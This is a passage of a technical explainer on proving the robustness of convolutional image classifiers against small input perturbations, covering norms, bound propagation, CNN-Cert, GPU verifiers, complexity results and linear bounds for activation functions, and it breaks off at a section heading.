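# Certified robustness bounds for convolutional neural networks and the effect of pooling choices

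## What a robustness certificate says about a convolutional network

A convolutional neural network gives an image a score for each class in a fixed list and predicts the class with the highest score. Training sets the network's weights so that the correct class scores highest on a large collection of labelled examples. Good networks also do well on new photographs, but they can misclassify an image that is almost identical to one they classify correctly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network misclassify it. They found a change that was hard to see for every network and image they tried, and they named the altered images adversarial examples.

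A robustness certificate is a proof, for one trained network and one image, that no change up to a stated size alters the network's answer. A failed attack doesn't prove this, because a stronger attack may succeed. Li, Xie and Li (2020) note in their survey, *SoK*, that attackers have got past many defences by adapting to them. However, a certificate covers only one image and one kind of change, and the certified answer can still be wrong.

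### Measuring a change

A perturbation is a list of numbers added to the pixel values. It is adversarial if it turns a correct answer into a wrong one. Its size depends on the norm used to measure it, and three norms are common. The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. The l2 norm is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l∞ norm (l-infinity) is the largest absolute change. If three pixel values change by 0.3, 0 and −0.4, the l1 norm is 0.7, the l2 norm is 0.5 and the l∞ norm is 0.4.

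The norms differ much more on real images, so a radius can be interpreted only if its norm is stated. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 numbers per image (32 × 32 pixels, three colours). Shifting every number by 8/255, which is eight brightness steps on the usual scale of 255, produces a change with an l∞ norm of about 0.03, an l2 norm of 1.7 and an l1 norm of 96.

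Researchers use the word "error" for three separate problems: changed inputs, faulty weights, and mistakes on unseen data. A certificate of this kind addresses only the first, where the weights stay fixed and the image changes. With faulty weights, the image stays fixed and the numbers inside the network are inaccurate, for instance because a chip stores them with too few digits. Error on unseen data, or generalisation error, is the share of new, unaltered images that the network gets wrong. A network can have low generalisation error without being robust. One small network that Szegedy and colleagues trained on handwritten digits got every training image right and only 1.64% of the test images wrong, but an average distortion of 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. A much simpler linear classifier misread 20% of the test digits, yet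 it took a distortion of 0.14 to reduce its accuracy to zero.

### Margins, radii and accuracy

The margin is the gap between the highest class score and the second highest. If an image gets 4.1 for "cat", 2.6 for "dog" and less for everything else, its margin is 1.5. Li and colleagues write verification as a minimisation of such gaps. Let x₀ be the original image, y₀ its true class, y′ any other class and f the scores. The task is to find, for each y′,

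min f(x)_{y₀} − f(x)_{y′} over all x within distance ε of x₀.

If all these minima are positive, no rival class can outscore the true one, and ε is a certified radius for that image. A verifier is the program that proves this. *Tightening Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Neural Networks via Minimizing the Over-Approximation Zone* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues) describes how some verifiers use binary search to find the largest radius they can prove. The verifier tries a radius, raises it if the proof succeeds, lowers it if the proof fails, and stops after a finite number of rounds.

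The true robust radius is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, and for most networks nobody knows it. An attack bound is the size of some perturbation that an attack found and that does change the answer. As long as the verifier is correct,

certified radius ≤ true robust radius ≤ attack bound.

Suppose a verifier proves a radius of 0.01 for an image, and an attack succeeds at 0.012. The network is fragile at that image, and no verifier could prove a much larger radius. If the verifier also proves 0.01 for another image, but the best attack succeeds only at 0.2, the true radius could be 0.015 or 0.19. A better verifier might later prove 0.12 for that second image, but the network would be no more robust than before. Because the true radius can lie anywhere between the two bounds, a network with a certified radius of 0.02 and an attack bound of 0.03 may be more or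 less robust than one with 0.01 and 0.08.

Given enough time, a complete verifier always finds either a proof of robustness or a perturbation that changes the network's answer. An incomplete verifier usually computes a lower bound on the minimum margin and returns "unknown" when that bound is negative. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) points out that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one.

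Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust at a fixed perturbation size. It is a lower limit on the share that is both correct and robust, and can be far below it. For one CIFAR-10 network with max pooling, Xiao and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 2.1%, while the upper limit on the true share was 93.9%.

Even with a strong complete verifier, the gap between certified and true robust accuracy can be too wide to show which of two networks is more robust. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives results for a convolutional network called CNN-7 and a wider version of it, on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with l∞ changes of up to 2/255. The verifier was α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.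 CNN-7 had a certified accuracy of 66.04%, with 6.58% of images timing out. The wider network had a certified accuracy of 60.28%, with 14.33% timing out. If every image that timed out were robust, the true figures would be 72.62% for CNN-7 and 74.61% for the wider network, so CNN-7 is easier to prove robust but may not be more robust.

A certificate is also only as reliable as the software that produces it. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition returned at least one result that the organisers counted as incorrect or as lacking a counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such result and solved 3,164 instances. Rounding is a subtler problem, because many verification algorithms assume exact real numbers while the network itself runs in finite precision. This difference can change the result for a case very close to the boundary.

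### The layers of a convolutional network

The input is a grid of pixels with three channels, for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides a filter over the input. The filter is a small grid of weights, often 3 × 3 for each channel. At each position, the layer multiplies every weight by the value beneath it, adds up the products and adds a constant. It uses the same weights at every position, so they are called shared weights. The results form a new grid, called a feature map. A layer usually has many filters, and each produces its own map.

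Dumoulin and Visin (2016) work through a small example in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*. A 3 × 3 filter fits onto a 4 × 4 image in four places, so the output is 2 × 2. If the image is flattened into 16 numbers, the layer multiplies them by a matrix with 4 rows and 16 columns. Each row contains the same nine weights in shifted positions and seven zeros. A fully connected layer of that shape, in which every input feeds every output, would have 64 independent weights. A convolution is therefore a fully connected layer with many zeros and repeated weights, so any bound that holds for fully connected layers also holds for convolutions, although computing it with the full matrix can waste a lot of computation.

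The stride is the number of positions the filter moves at each step. For an input of width i, a filter of width k, stride s and a border of p zeros on each side, the output width is ⌊(i + 2p − k)/s⌋ + 1, where the half-brackets mean rounding down. A 3 × 3 filter with stride 2 on a 5 × 5 image with a border of one zero gives a 3 × 3 output. Convolutions with stride 1 shrink an image slowly. In an example from *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a 240 × 240 image is still 200 × 200 after ten layers of 5 × 5 filters. Designers who want a much smaller grid use a convolution with a stride of 2 or more, or a pooling layer.

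The receptive field of a value is the patch of the original image that can affect it. After one 3 × 3 convolution, that patch is 3 × 3 pixels. Pooling over 2 × 2 windows with stride 2, followed by a second 3 × 3 convolution, enlarges it to 8 × 8. Small changes to many pixels can therefore add up in a single value deep in the network.

An activation follows a convolution and applies a nonlinear function to each value separately. The most common is the ReLU, max(0, x), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Without activations, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to a single linear function.

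A pooling layer reduces each group of neighbouring values, called the pooling window, to one value. Max pooling keeps the largest value, and average pooling takes the mean. Global average pooling replaces a whole feature map with its mean. *Network In Network* (2013) proposed it as a substitute for the fully connected layers at the end of a classifier, with one map per class. Suppose a window has 0.2 and 0.9 in the top row and 0.4 and 0.1 in the bottom row. For the global average, suppose this window is one quarter of a 4 × 4 map whose other three quarters have means of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.6.

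| Operation | Output | Range if every value moves by up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Max pooling | 0.9 | 0.8 to 1.0 |
| Average pooling | 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Strided convolution, weights 0.5, 0.3, −0.2, 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.19 to 0.47 |
| Global average pooling | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 |

Averages and strided convolutions are linear, so a verifier can handle them exactly. Max pooling is linear only while the same entry in the window remains the largest. If a window contains 0.9 and 0.4 and each value can move by up to 0.3, the 0.9 can drop to 0.6 while the 0.4 rises to 0.7, so a different entry sets the output. Max pooling is common enough that verifiers can't ignore it. VGG16, a classic image classifier with 138 million parameters, uses it, and Ladner and colleagues include VGG16 among the competition's benchmarks.

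### Two routes to a certificate

Bound propagation starts from the set of allowed images and carries bounds through the network. At each nonlinear layer, the verifier bounds the range of every input value and then encloses the function between two linear functions over that range. This is called a linear relaxation. For a ReLU whose input lies between −1 and 2, the line ⅔(x + 1) is an upper bound and the constant 0 is a lower bound. A composition of linear functions is linear, so the verifier can substitute backwards, layer by layer, until the margin has a lower bound of the form a·x + b in the pixel values x. Over all images within l∞ distance ε of x₀, the minimum of that bound is a·x₀ + b − ε‖a‖₁, where ‖a‖₁ is the l1 norm of a. If this minimum is positive for every rival class, the image is certified. *CNN-Cert* (Boopathy, Weng and colleagues, 2018) derives such bounds for networks with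 convolutions and pooling. Each relaxation allows values that the network never produces, and this slack builds up with depth. Branch and bound reduces the slack by splitting the problem into cases, for example one where a given ReLU is on and one where it is off, and bounding each case separately. The best tools of 2026 combine bound propagation with branch and bound.

A Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. If the whole network has the constant L in the l2 norm, a perturbation of size δ moves the list of scores by at most Lδ, and the difference between any two scores by at most √2·Lδ. No perturbation smaller than margin/(√2·L) can therefore change the answer. With a margin of 1.5 and L = 10, that gives a certified radius of about 0.106. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) states a general result of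 this form. Szegedy and colleagues bounded L by multiplying the constants of the separate layers. This takes little computation but is pessimistic, because the input that one layer stretches most may not be one that the next layer stretches much. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of 1,024, even if the network's true constant is much smaller. A small bound rules out adversarial examples below a given size, but a large bound doesn't establish whether they exist.

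### Why exact verification is hard

Both routes compute bounds because deciding exactly whether some allowed input produces a wrong answer is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A problem is in NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. It is NP-complete if, in addition, every other problem in NP translates into it, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Few researchers expect such a method to exist.

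In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) repair the original 2017 proof, which had gaps in both the NP-membership and NP-hardness arguments. Membership in NP relies on each ReLU being either on or off. Once the on/off pattern is fixed, the network is linear, and a linear program can decide reachability for that pattern in polynomial time. Finding the right pattern is difficult because n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ patterns.

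For the other direction, the proof encodes 3-SAT, the problem of assigning true or false to n variables so that m clauses such as "A or not B or C" all hold. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. The expression max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) equals ½ when x is 0 or 1 and is smaller in between. One ReLU per clause outputs 0 if the clause holds and 1 if it fails. The network adds the expressions for all the variables and subtracts the clause outputs, so the result reaches n/2 exactly when all inputs are 0 or 1 and all clauses hold. This takes one hidden layer with 2n + m ReLUs, and the allowed inputs form an l∞ ball of radius ½ around the point with every coordinate at ½. The competition organisers use a related encoding of 100 formulas with known answers to catch bugs in verifiers.

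Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, prove that the search for a counterexample is NP-complete even when no layer has more than four neurons. The problem is also hard for convolutional networks, since a filter as large as its input is a fully connected layer. Max pooling keeps the problem in the same class because it can be built from linear terms and ReLUs. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, shows how to write max(x₁, x₂) as max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + x₂, which uses one ReLU, and three such steps compute the maximum of a 2 × 2 window. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that computing exact Lipschitz constants is similarly hard, even for ReLU networks with two layers.

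Approximating the robust radius is also hard in the worst case. Li and colleagues report that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee to certify even a fixed fraction of the true radius on every network. Actual networks can be easier to verify. Across six convolutional networks and 60,000 test cases, α,β-CROWN left only 2,994 cases unsettled after 1,000 seconds each. However, those six networks were trained with methods that aim at provable robustness. On networks with ordinary training, verifiers tend either to run for a very long time or to return bounds too loose to use.

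## Carrying bounds over from fully connected to convolutional layers

A fully connected layer computes Wx + b, where x is the list of inputs, W is a matrix of weights and b is a list of constants. In a convolution, W is the matrix of shifted filter copies described earlier. For example, the filter (2, −1) fits in three positions along four inputs, so the rows of W are (2, −1, 0, 0), (0, 2, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 2, −1). A stride of 2 would keep only the first and third rows.

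Bounds proved for every W therefore also hold for convolutional layers. *Robust Upper Bounds for Adversarial Training* (Bertsimas, Boix and colleagues, 2021) uses this argument to extend its bounds on the worst-case training loss to convolutional networks.

Computing with the full matrix is wasteful even for small images. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, contains 28 × 28 greyscale images. A convolution with five 3 × 3 filters turns one such image into 3,380 values. Its full matrix has 2,649,920 entries, of which at most 30,420 are nonzero, and these are copies of only 45 weights.

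### Shared inputs and tightness

If each of the four inputs can move by up to 0.1, each output of the filter (2, −1) can move by up to 0.3. If the next layer adds the three outputs, a verifier that stores only a range for each output adds the three ranges and calculates that the sum can move by up to 0.9. The sum could rise by 0.9 only if the second input fell to raise the first output and, at the same time, rose to raise the second.

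Substituting back to the inputs removes the contradiction. The sum of the outputs is

(2x₁ − x₂) + (2x₂ − x₃) + (2x₃ − x₄) = 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₄,

which can move by at most 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 0.5. Both bounds are sound, but only the second is exact. Convolutions aren't special in this respect, since all the outputs of a fully connected layer share all its inputs.

Adding up ranges layer by layer is called interval bound propagation, and the substitution is the backward step of ordinary bound propagation. Once a network has activations, neither method always gives tighter bounds. Liu, Tomioka and Cevher (2019) explain why in *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks*. Back-substitution tracks how values depend on each other, which interval propagation ignores, but it replaces each activation with straight lines, while interval propagation applies the activation exactly.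 For example, Liu and colleagues enclose a ReLU between two parallel lines. If its input lies between −1 and 2, the lower line is ⅔x, which falls to −⅔, whereas interval propagation gives the correct minimum of 0.

Liu and colleagues therefore compute both interval and back-substitution bounds at every layer and keep the tighter one for each value. They find that interval bounds tend to be tighter in networks with few layers or very narrow layers, and back-substitution bounds in most others. Interval bounds also take far fewer operations, on the order of Nn² for N layers of n values each, compared with N²n³ for back-substitution.

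### How CNN-Cert computes a radius

In 2018 the main bound-propagation verifiers, such as Fast-Lin and CROWN, handled only fully connected layers, so users had to convert a convolutional network to fully connected form before verifying it. CNN-Cert, by Boopathy and colleagues, bounds convolutional layers directly. It treats the network as a chain of blocks, finds linear upper and lower bounds for each block, and combines them from the output back to the input.

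The basic block is an activation σ followed by a convolution. CNN-Cert starts with a range for every value y that enters the activation, and encloses the activation between two lines over that range:

α_L(y + β_L) ≤ σ(y) ≤ α_U(y + β_U).

The choice of upper and lower lines depends on the activation function. The convolution multiplies each activation by a weight. For an upper bound on the result, CNN-Cert uses the upper line where the weight is positive and the lower line where it is negative, because a negative weight reverses the inequality. The new coefficients are W⁺α_U + W⁻α_L, where W⁺ holds the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones. Swapping the two lines gives the lower bound.

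In the small example, suppose the four inputs are 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0, and each can change by up to 0.1. Each of the three outputs passes through a ReLU, and the next layer adds the results.

- The first output lies between 0.5 and 1.1. Its ReLU is always on, so the upper line is y₁ itself.
- The second lies between −0.2 and 0.4, and its upper line is ⅔(y₂ + 0.2).
- The third lies between −0.7 and −0.1. Its ReLU is always off and contributes 0.

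The sum is therefore at most y₁ + ⅔y₂ + 0.13. Writing y₁ and y₂ in terms of the inputs gives 2x₁ + ⅓x₂ − ⅔x₃ + 0.13, which equals 1.0 at the original inputs and can rise by at most 0.3, so the upper bound is 1.3. The inputs 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 1.0 reach this bound. Adding the separate ranges would give an upper bound of 1.5.

Substituting through an earlier convolution produces another convolution with a wider filter. Without the ReLUs, for example, the filter (1, 1, 1), which adds three outputs, combines with (2, −1) to give (2, 1, 1, −1). The backward pass can therefore stay in convolution form all the way to the pixels. It never has to build the full matrix, because coefficients outside the receptive field are zero.

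In the example with ReLUs, the three copies of (2, −1) are multiplied by 1, ⅔ and 0, so they no longer have the same weights. CNN-Cert therefore has to store separate coefficients for each position, and from there on it still benefits from the zeros but no longer from the repeated weights.

At the pixels, the verifier has a linear bound a·x + b for each class score. Under l∞ perturbations of size ε, a·x can move by ε‖a‖₁. For a general lp norm the limit is ε‖a‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The lq norm is called the dual of the lp norm. The dual of l∞ is l1, the dual of l1 is l∞, and l2 is its own dual. With a = (2, 1, 1, −1) and ε = 0.1, the sum can move by 0.5 under l∞, 0.26 under l2 and 0.2 under l1. The upper and lower bounds on a score are thus

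a_U·x₀ + b_U + ε‖a_U‖_q and a_L·x₀ + b_L − ε‖a_L‖_q.

CNN-Cert computes the ranges at the hidden layers with the same procedure, treating each one in turn as the output and carrying its bounds back to the pixels. A deep network therefore needs many backward passes.

CNN-Cert finds the radius by binary search. At each ε, it checks whether the lower bound on the predicted class's score exceeds the upper bound on a rival's. It can't solve for ε in one step because the hidden ranges, and therefore the lines around the activations, also change with ε. Boopathy and colleagues write this test with separate bounds on the two scores, which can itself lose tightness, as in the ±0.9 example. Bounding the difference between the scores instead lets the terms for shared pixels cancel.

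### Batch normalisation and residual blocks

Batch normalisation rescales the values in a network to keep training stable. The scale and shift depend on the current batch of images during training but are constant afterwards, so the layer is then linear and CNN-Cert handles it exactly. Even so, Boopathy and colleagues certified a much smaller average l∞ radius for a four-layer MNIST network with batch normalisation (0.0105) than for one without it (0.0492). The attack bound also fell, from 0.149 to 0.079, so the normalised network may well be less robust. It also seems harder to certify, because its certified radius fell by a factor of nearly five while the attack bound roughly halved.

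A residual block adds its input to the output of its convolutions. If A is the matrix of coefficients that CNN-Cert computes for the convolutions, the coefficients for the whole block are A + I, where I is the identity matrix. Adding the coefficients before computing a range lets opposing terms in the two branches cancel. For example, if the convolutions compute −0.5x and the shortcut carries x, the block outputs 0.5x. If x can vary by up to 0.1, the output can vary by up to 0.05. Bounding the branches separately and adding their ranges would give 0.15.

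On MNIST networks with two, three and four residual blocks, the average certified l∞ radii were 0.0197, 0.0202 and 0.0166, and the attack bounds were 0.035, 0.042 and 0.068. The ratio of the attack bound to the certified radius therefore grew from 1.8 with two blocks to 4.1 with four.

### Certified radii on networks without pooling

Fast-Lin and CROWN are special cases of CNN-Cert. Fast-Lin gives the two lines bounding each ReLU the same slope, while CROWN allows different slopes. With the same lines, the methods should produce the same certificates. On an eight-layer MNIST network, CNN-Cert and CROWN both certified an average l∞ radius of 0.0203 with one choice of ReLU lines and 0.0237 with another. CNN-Cert was between 2.5 and 11.4 times faster, depending on the norm and the lines.

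CNN-Cert's larger radii in other comparisons come from better linear bounds on the activations, and its handling of convolutions affects only the running time. On a four-layer MNIST network with five filters per layer, CNN-Cert certified an average l∞ radius of 0.0491 with its own linear bounds and 0.0406 with Fast-Lin's, the same radius that Fast-Lin itself certified. A slower method based on linear programming reached 0.0456, and multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gave 0.0002.

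The attack bound for that network was 0.149, about three times the certified radius. The gap was much larger in the other norms. Under l2, the certified radius was 0.179 and the attack bound was 3.14, and under l1 they were 0.336 and 14.5. These figures are averages over ten test images per network, so small differences mean little.

The gap between the certified l∞ radius and the attack bound widened with depth. In networks with five filters per layer, going from two layers to eight lowered the certified radius from 0.0416 to 0.0237 and raised the attack bound from 0.115 to 0.164. Neither result settles whether deeper networks are more fragile, though the certificates alone might suggest that they are and the attacks suggest the opposite.

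The simple Lipschitz product beat CNN-Cert on the two-layer network in two of the three norms, certifying 0.257 against 0.157 under l2 and 0.987 against 0.327 under l1. With three layers, CNN-Cert was ahead in every norm. Liu and colleagues point out a likely reason for CNN-Cert's weakness under l2 and l1: bound propagation gives each hidden value its own range, and a set of separate ranges has the shape of an l∞ ball.

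### Cost, and why depth erodes the gain

Consider an r × r image and a network of m layers, each with n filters of size k × k. A layer has about r²n values, so multiplying two full matrices of that size takes about (r²n)³ operations. Back-substitution needs roughly one such multiplication for each pair of layers, which gives O(r⁶m²n³). Boopathy and colleagues state a cost of O(r²m⁶k⁴n³) for CNN-Cert. Constants aside, the ratio of the first cost to the second is

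r⁶m²n³ / (r²m⁶k⁴n³) = (r/mk)⁴.

For a four-layer MNIST network with 3 × 3 filters this is (28/12)⁴, or about 30. For a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network it is (32/21)⁴, or about 5.

The table compares this ratio with the speed-ups Boopathy and colleagues measured for l2 radii on networks with five 3 × 3 filters per layer. Dense Fast-Lin uses full matrices. Sparse Fast-Lin, a version they wrote themselves, stores only the nonzero entries.

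| Network | (r/mk)⁴ | Speed-up over dense Fast-Lin | Speed-up over sparse Fast-Lin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 474 | 11.7 | 20.9 |
| MNIST, 3 layers | 94 | 15.8 | 9.2 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 30 | 10.5 | 5.0 |
| MNIST, 6 layers | 5.9 | 5.6 | 2.3 |
| MNIST, 8 layers | 1.9 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers | 21 | 10.1 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | 5.4 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 8 layers | 3.2 | 4.2 | 1.0 |

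The formula greatly overstates the speed-up for shallow networks. CNN-Cert needed only 0.06 seconds for the two-layer network, so fixed overheads probably matter there. For six or more layers, the formula predicts about the right speed-up. Individual timings are noisy. Under l∞, the speed-up for the four-layer network was 3.9 instead of 10.5, mainly because CNN-Cert took 2.33 seconds instead of 0.88.

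The gain shrinks with depth because receptive fields grow, leaving fewer zero coefficients to skip. After one 3 × 3 convolution, a value depends on 9 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image, so nearly all its coefficients are zero. After seven, it depends on 15 × 15 pixels, or 29% of the image. In the formula, the gain disappears once mk reaches r.

Comparing CNN-Cert with sparse Fast-Lin is the fairer test of convolution form, because both methods skip the zeros. CNN-Cert's speed advantage over sparse Fast-Lin had almost disappeared by eight layers, and with wider layers CNN-Cert was slower. On an eight-layer MNIST network with 20 filters per layer, CNN-Cert took 422 seconds and sparse Fast-Lin took about 60% as long. The headline 17-fold speed-up over Fast-Lin comes from a comparison with the dense version on a three-layer network.

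Later work moved the same calculation onto graphics processors (GPUs), which multiply dense matrices quickly but are slower when zeros are scattered through them. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2020) describes GPUPoly, which works out in advance which coefficients can be nonzero. For each hidden value, it finds the dependence set, meaning the earlier values that can affect that value. In one example, a value depends on a 3 × 3 × 2 block in the layer before and a 4 × 4 × 2 block, or 32 of 72 values, in the layer before that. GPUPoly packs the coefficients for each block into a small dense matrix and multiplies these smaller matrices.

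This saves memory as well as time. Müller and colleagues report that standard matrix routines ran out of GPU memory on networks with about 170,000 hidden values. GPUPoly proved robustness for a 34-layer residual network with about a million hidden values in roughly 34.5 milliseconds. Its proofs also account for rounding errors.

### Convolution structure in current verifiers

CNN-Cert and GPUPoly use the structure of convolutions to reduce the computation needed for a known bound. A newer method, presented in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), uses this structure to make a tighter bound practical to compute. It addresses the weakness of bound propagation under the l2 norm.

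The filter (2, −1) illustrates the loss under l2. If the four inputs can move by a total l2 distance of 0.1, each of the three outputs can move by up to 0.22. Adding these ranges gives a limit of 0.67 on the change in the outputs' sum, but the true limit is 0.26. The smallest box around a ball in n dimensions has corners √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, which is a factor of 55 for the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image. A verifier that bounds activations over the whole box therefore includes combinations of values that no permitted image can produce.

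SDP-CROWN, a 2025 method by some of the same researchers, also keeps an ellipsoid around the values that enter each activation layer. "SDP" stands for semidefinite programming, a kind of optimisation that can describe such shapes. The ellipsoid must line up with the coordinate axes, but multiplying by a weight matrix usually tilts it, so SDP-CROWN encloses the tilted ellipsoid in a larger one that lines up with the axes. If the tilted ellipsoid is long and thin, much of the larger one lies outside it.

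The new method, affine-image SDP-CROWN, keeps the tilted shape. It describes the values entering an activation layer as Wx + b, where x ranges over the previous layer's ellipsoid. This description is exact at the first layer, and at later layers the only error in the shape is the error already in the previous layer's ellipsoid. The method also adjusts the slopes of its linear bounds to fit this smaller region.

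Convolutions matter because one step in computing the bound is slow. The bound includes a penalty σ that must be at least the largest eigenvalue of a matrix built from WᵀW, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged. The largest eigenvalue measures how strongly a matrix can stretch a vector. The verifier would have to recompute it repeatedly while tuning the bound, which takes too long for large matrices. Chiu and colleagues instead use a simpler upper limit, the largest row sum of absolute values. The verifier can lower this limit by rescaling the rows and columns.

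For a convolution, most entries of WᵀW are zero, because two inputs interact only if some position of the filter covers both. With the filter (2, −1), the matrix is

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 4 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ | −2 | 5 | −2 | 0 |
| x₃ | 0 | −2 | 5 | −2 |
| x₄ | 0 | 0 | −2 | 1 |

The largest row total is 9 and the largest eigenvalue is about 7.8, so the simple limit is fairly tight even without rescaling. For a k × k filter, each input interacts with at most (2k − 1) × (2k − 1) positions. With the 4 × 4 filters in the test networks, that is 49 positions, compared with 1,024 in a CIFAR-10 image. The terms for all other positions are zero, so the GPU code saves time by computing only the local ones. The zeros also help keep the row totals close to the eigenvalue.

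Chiu and colleagues tested the method on five networks whose training didn't limit their Lipschitz constants. Each has two convolutional and two fully connected layers. The table gives certified accuracy in percent under l2 perturbations. β-CROWN combines bound propagation with branch and bound, and each method that uses branch and bound had 150 seconds per image. The last column is the share of images that attacks failed to break, which is an upper bound on certified accuracy.

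| Network | Radius | β-CROWN | SDP-CROWN (2025) | Affine-image | Affine-image, branch and bound | Limit from attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-small NOR | 0.15 | 29.5 | 42 | 69 | 86.5 | 98 |
| MNIST, CNN-small ADV | 0.25 | 2.5 | 33 | 90.5 | 96.5 | 98.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-small NOR | 8/255 | 24 | 34.5 | 51.5 | 61.5 | 75.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 32/255 | 12.5 | 9 | 39.5 | 49 | 63.5 |
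| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv4 | 32/255 | 12.5 | 14.5 | 37.5 | 42 | 53 |

In the second row, certified accuracy rises from 2.5% to 96.5% for the same network at the same radius, so the verifier caused almost all of the earlier shortfall. The CIFAR-10 networks still have gaps of 11 to 14.5 percentage points between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, which could come from loose bounds, weak attacks or both.

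The gains are smaller on networks with small Lipschitz constants, where the 2025 method already worked well. The new method without branch and bound adds 2 to 11.5 points on these networks. It also takes longer on the harder networks, at about 25 seconds per image on CNN-A-Adv compared with 8 for the 2025 method. So far it supports only ReLU networks, and none of the test networks has a pooling layer. On the five networks in the table, it used the tilted shape only at the first layer, so these results don't show how much that shape would help in deeper layers.

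Every bound for fully connected layers also applies to a transposed convolution, a linear layer that multiplies by the transpose of a convolution's matrix and so enlarges a grid. But Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, found that α-CROWN, a widely used bound-propagation method, had no built-in support for this layer. To verify a network that reconstructs images from radio signals, they replaced each transposed convolution with a step that enlarges the grid by copying values, followed by an ordinary convolution, and retrained the network. Image quality fell by at most 0.35 decibels, but the certificates apply only to the retrained network.

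Le and colleagues also got much tighter bounds by keeping track of shared inputs. One kind of radio interference rotates all the received symbols by the same unknown angle. Giving each symbol its own range treats the rotations as independent, which is the same mistake as adding the three ranges in the filter example. Le and colleagues instead added the rotation to the front of the network as a linear layer with two inputs. For their largest network, this reduced the median bound on the reconstruction error from 0.46 to 0.27.

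## Linear bounds for activation functions

Bound propagation handles convolutions exactly but replaces every activation with two straight lines. The choice of lines therefore strongly affects the radius it can certify.

### ReLU

A ReLU needs a relaxation only if its input range [l, u] contains both negative and positive values. On any other range it is already linear, equal to either 0 or x.

The ReLU is convex, so over the range it never rises above the line that joins its end points (l, 0) and (u, u):

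ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

Every upper line must be at least 0 at l and at least u at u, so no other upper line is lower anywhere in the range. The lower line can be any line αx with a slope α between 0 and 1, since αx ≤ x for positive x and αx ≤ 0 for negative x.

On the range [−1, 3], the upper line is ¾(x + 1). The table compares four lower lines, and its last column shows what we can prove with each one about a tiny network with output ReLU(x) − ½x + 0.2. The −½x term could come from a shortcut around the ReLU.

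| Lower line | Value at −1 | Value at 3 | Area between upper and lower line | Proved minimum of ReLU(x) − ½x + 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | −1.3 |
| ½x | −0.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 0.2 |
| ¾x | −0.75 | 2.25 | 3 | −0.05 |
| x | −1 | 3 | 2 | −0.3 |

The true minimum is 0.2, at x = 0. If the output is a margin, the network is robust, but only the line ½x proves it, even though the line x encloses half as much area. The line ½x works because its slope makes the relaxed ReLU cancel the term −½x exactly. The best slope therefore depends on what the rest of the network does with the same input.

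Because every slope from 0 to 1 is sound, a verifier can search for good slopes without rechecking the proof. α-CROWN adjusts the slopes of all the ReLUs together by gradient steps. Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, write this search as

max over α of [ min over x of g(α)·x + h(α) ],

where g(α)·x + h(α) is the linear lower bound on the margin after back-substitution. The verifier can stop at any step and still have a valid bound.

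### S-shaped activations

The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and the functions tanh and arctan all have an S shape. They are convex for negative inputs and concave for positive ones, and they are steepest at zero. Verifiers enclose them with chords, which join two points on the curve, and tangents, which touch it at one point. A chord lies above a convex stretch and below a concave one, while a tangent does the reverse. The lines therefore depend on where the range lies:

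- If the range is entirely negative, the chord between the end points is the upper line, and any tangent is a sound lower line.
- If the range is entirely positive, the chord is the lower line, and any tangent is a sound upper line.
- If the range crosses zero, a tangent can cut through the curve. A tangent just to the right of zero, for instance, is so steep that it can fall below the curve at the left end.

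In the third case, the verifier looks for the line that starts at the left end of the curve and touches it again at a positive point x*. That point satisfies

f′(x*) = (f(x*) − f(l)) / (x* − l),

where f is the activation and f′ its slope. The tangent at x*, or at any point further right, is a sound upper line. If x* lies beyond u, the chord is the upper line instead. The lower line follows from the same construction starting at the right end.

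For the sigmoid on [−2, 2], x* is about 0.92. The upper line is 0.204x + 0.527 and the lower line is 0.204x + 0.473.

### The smallest area and its limits

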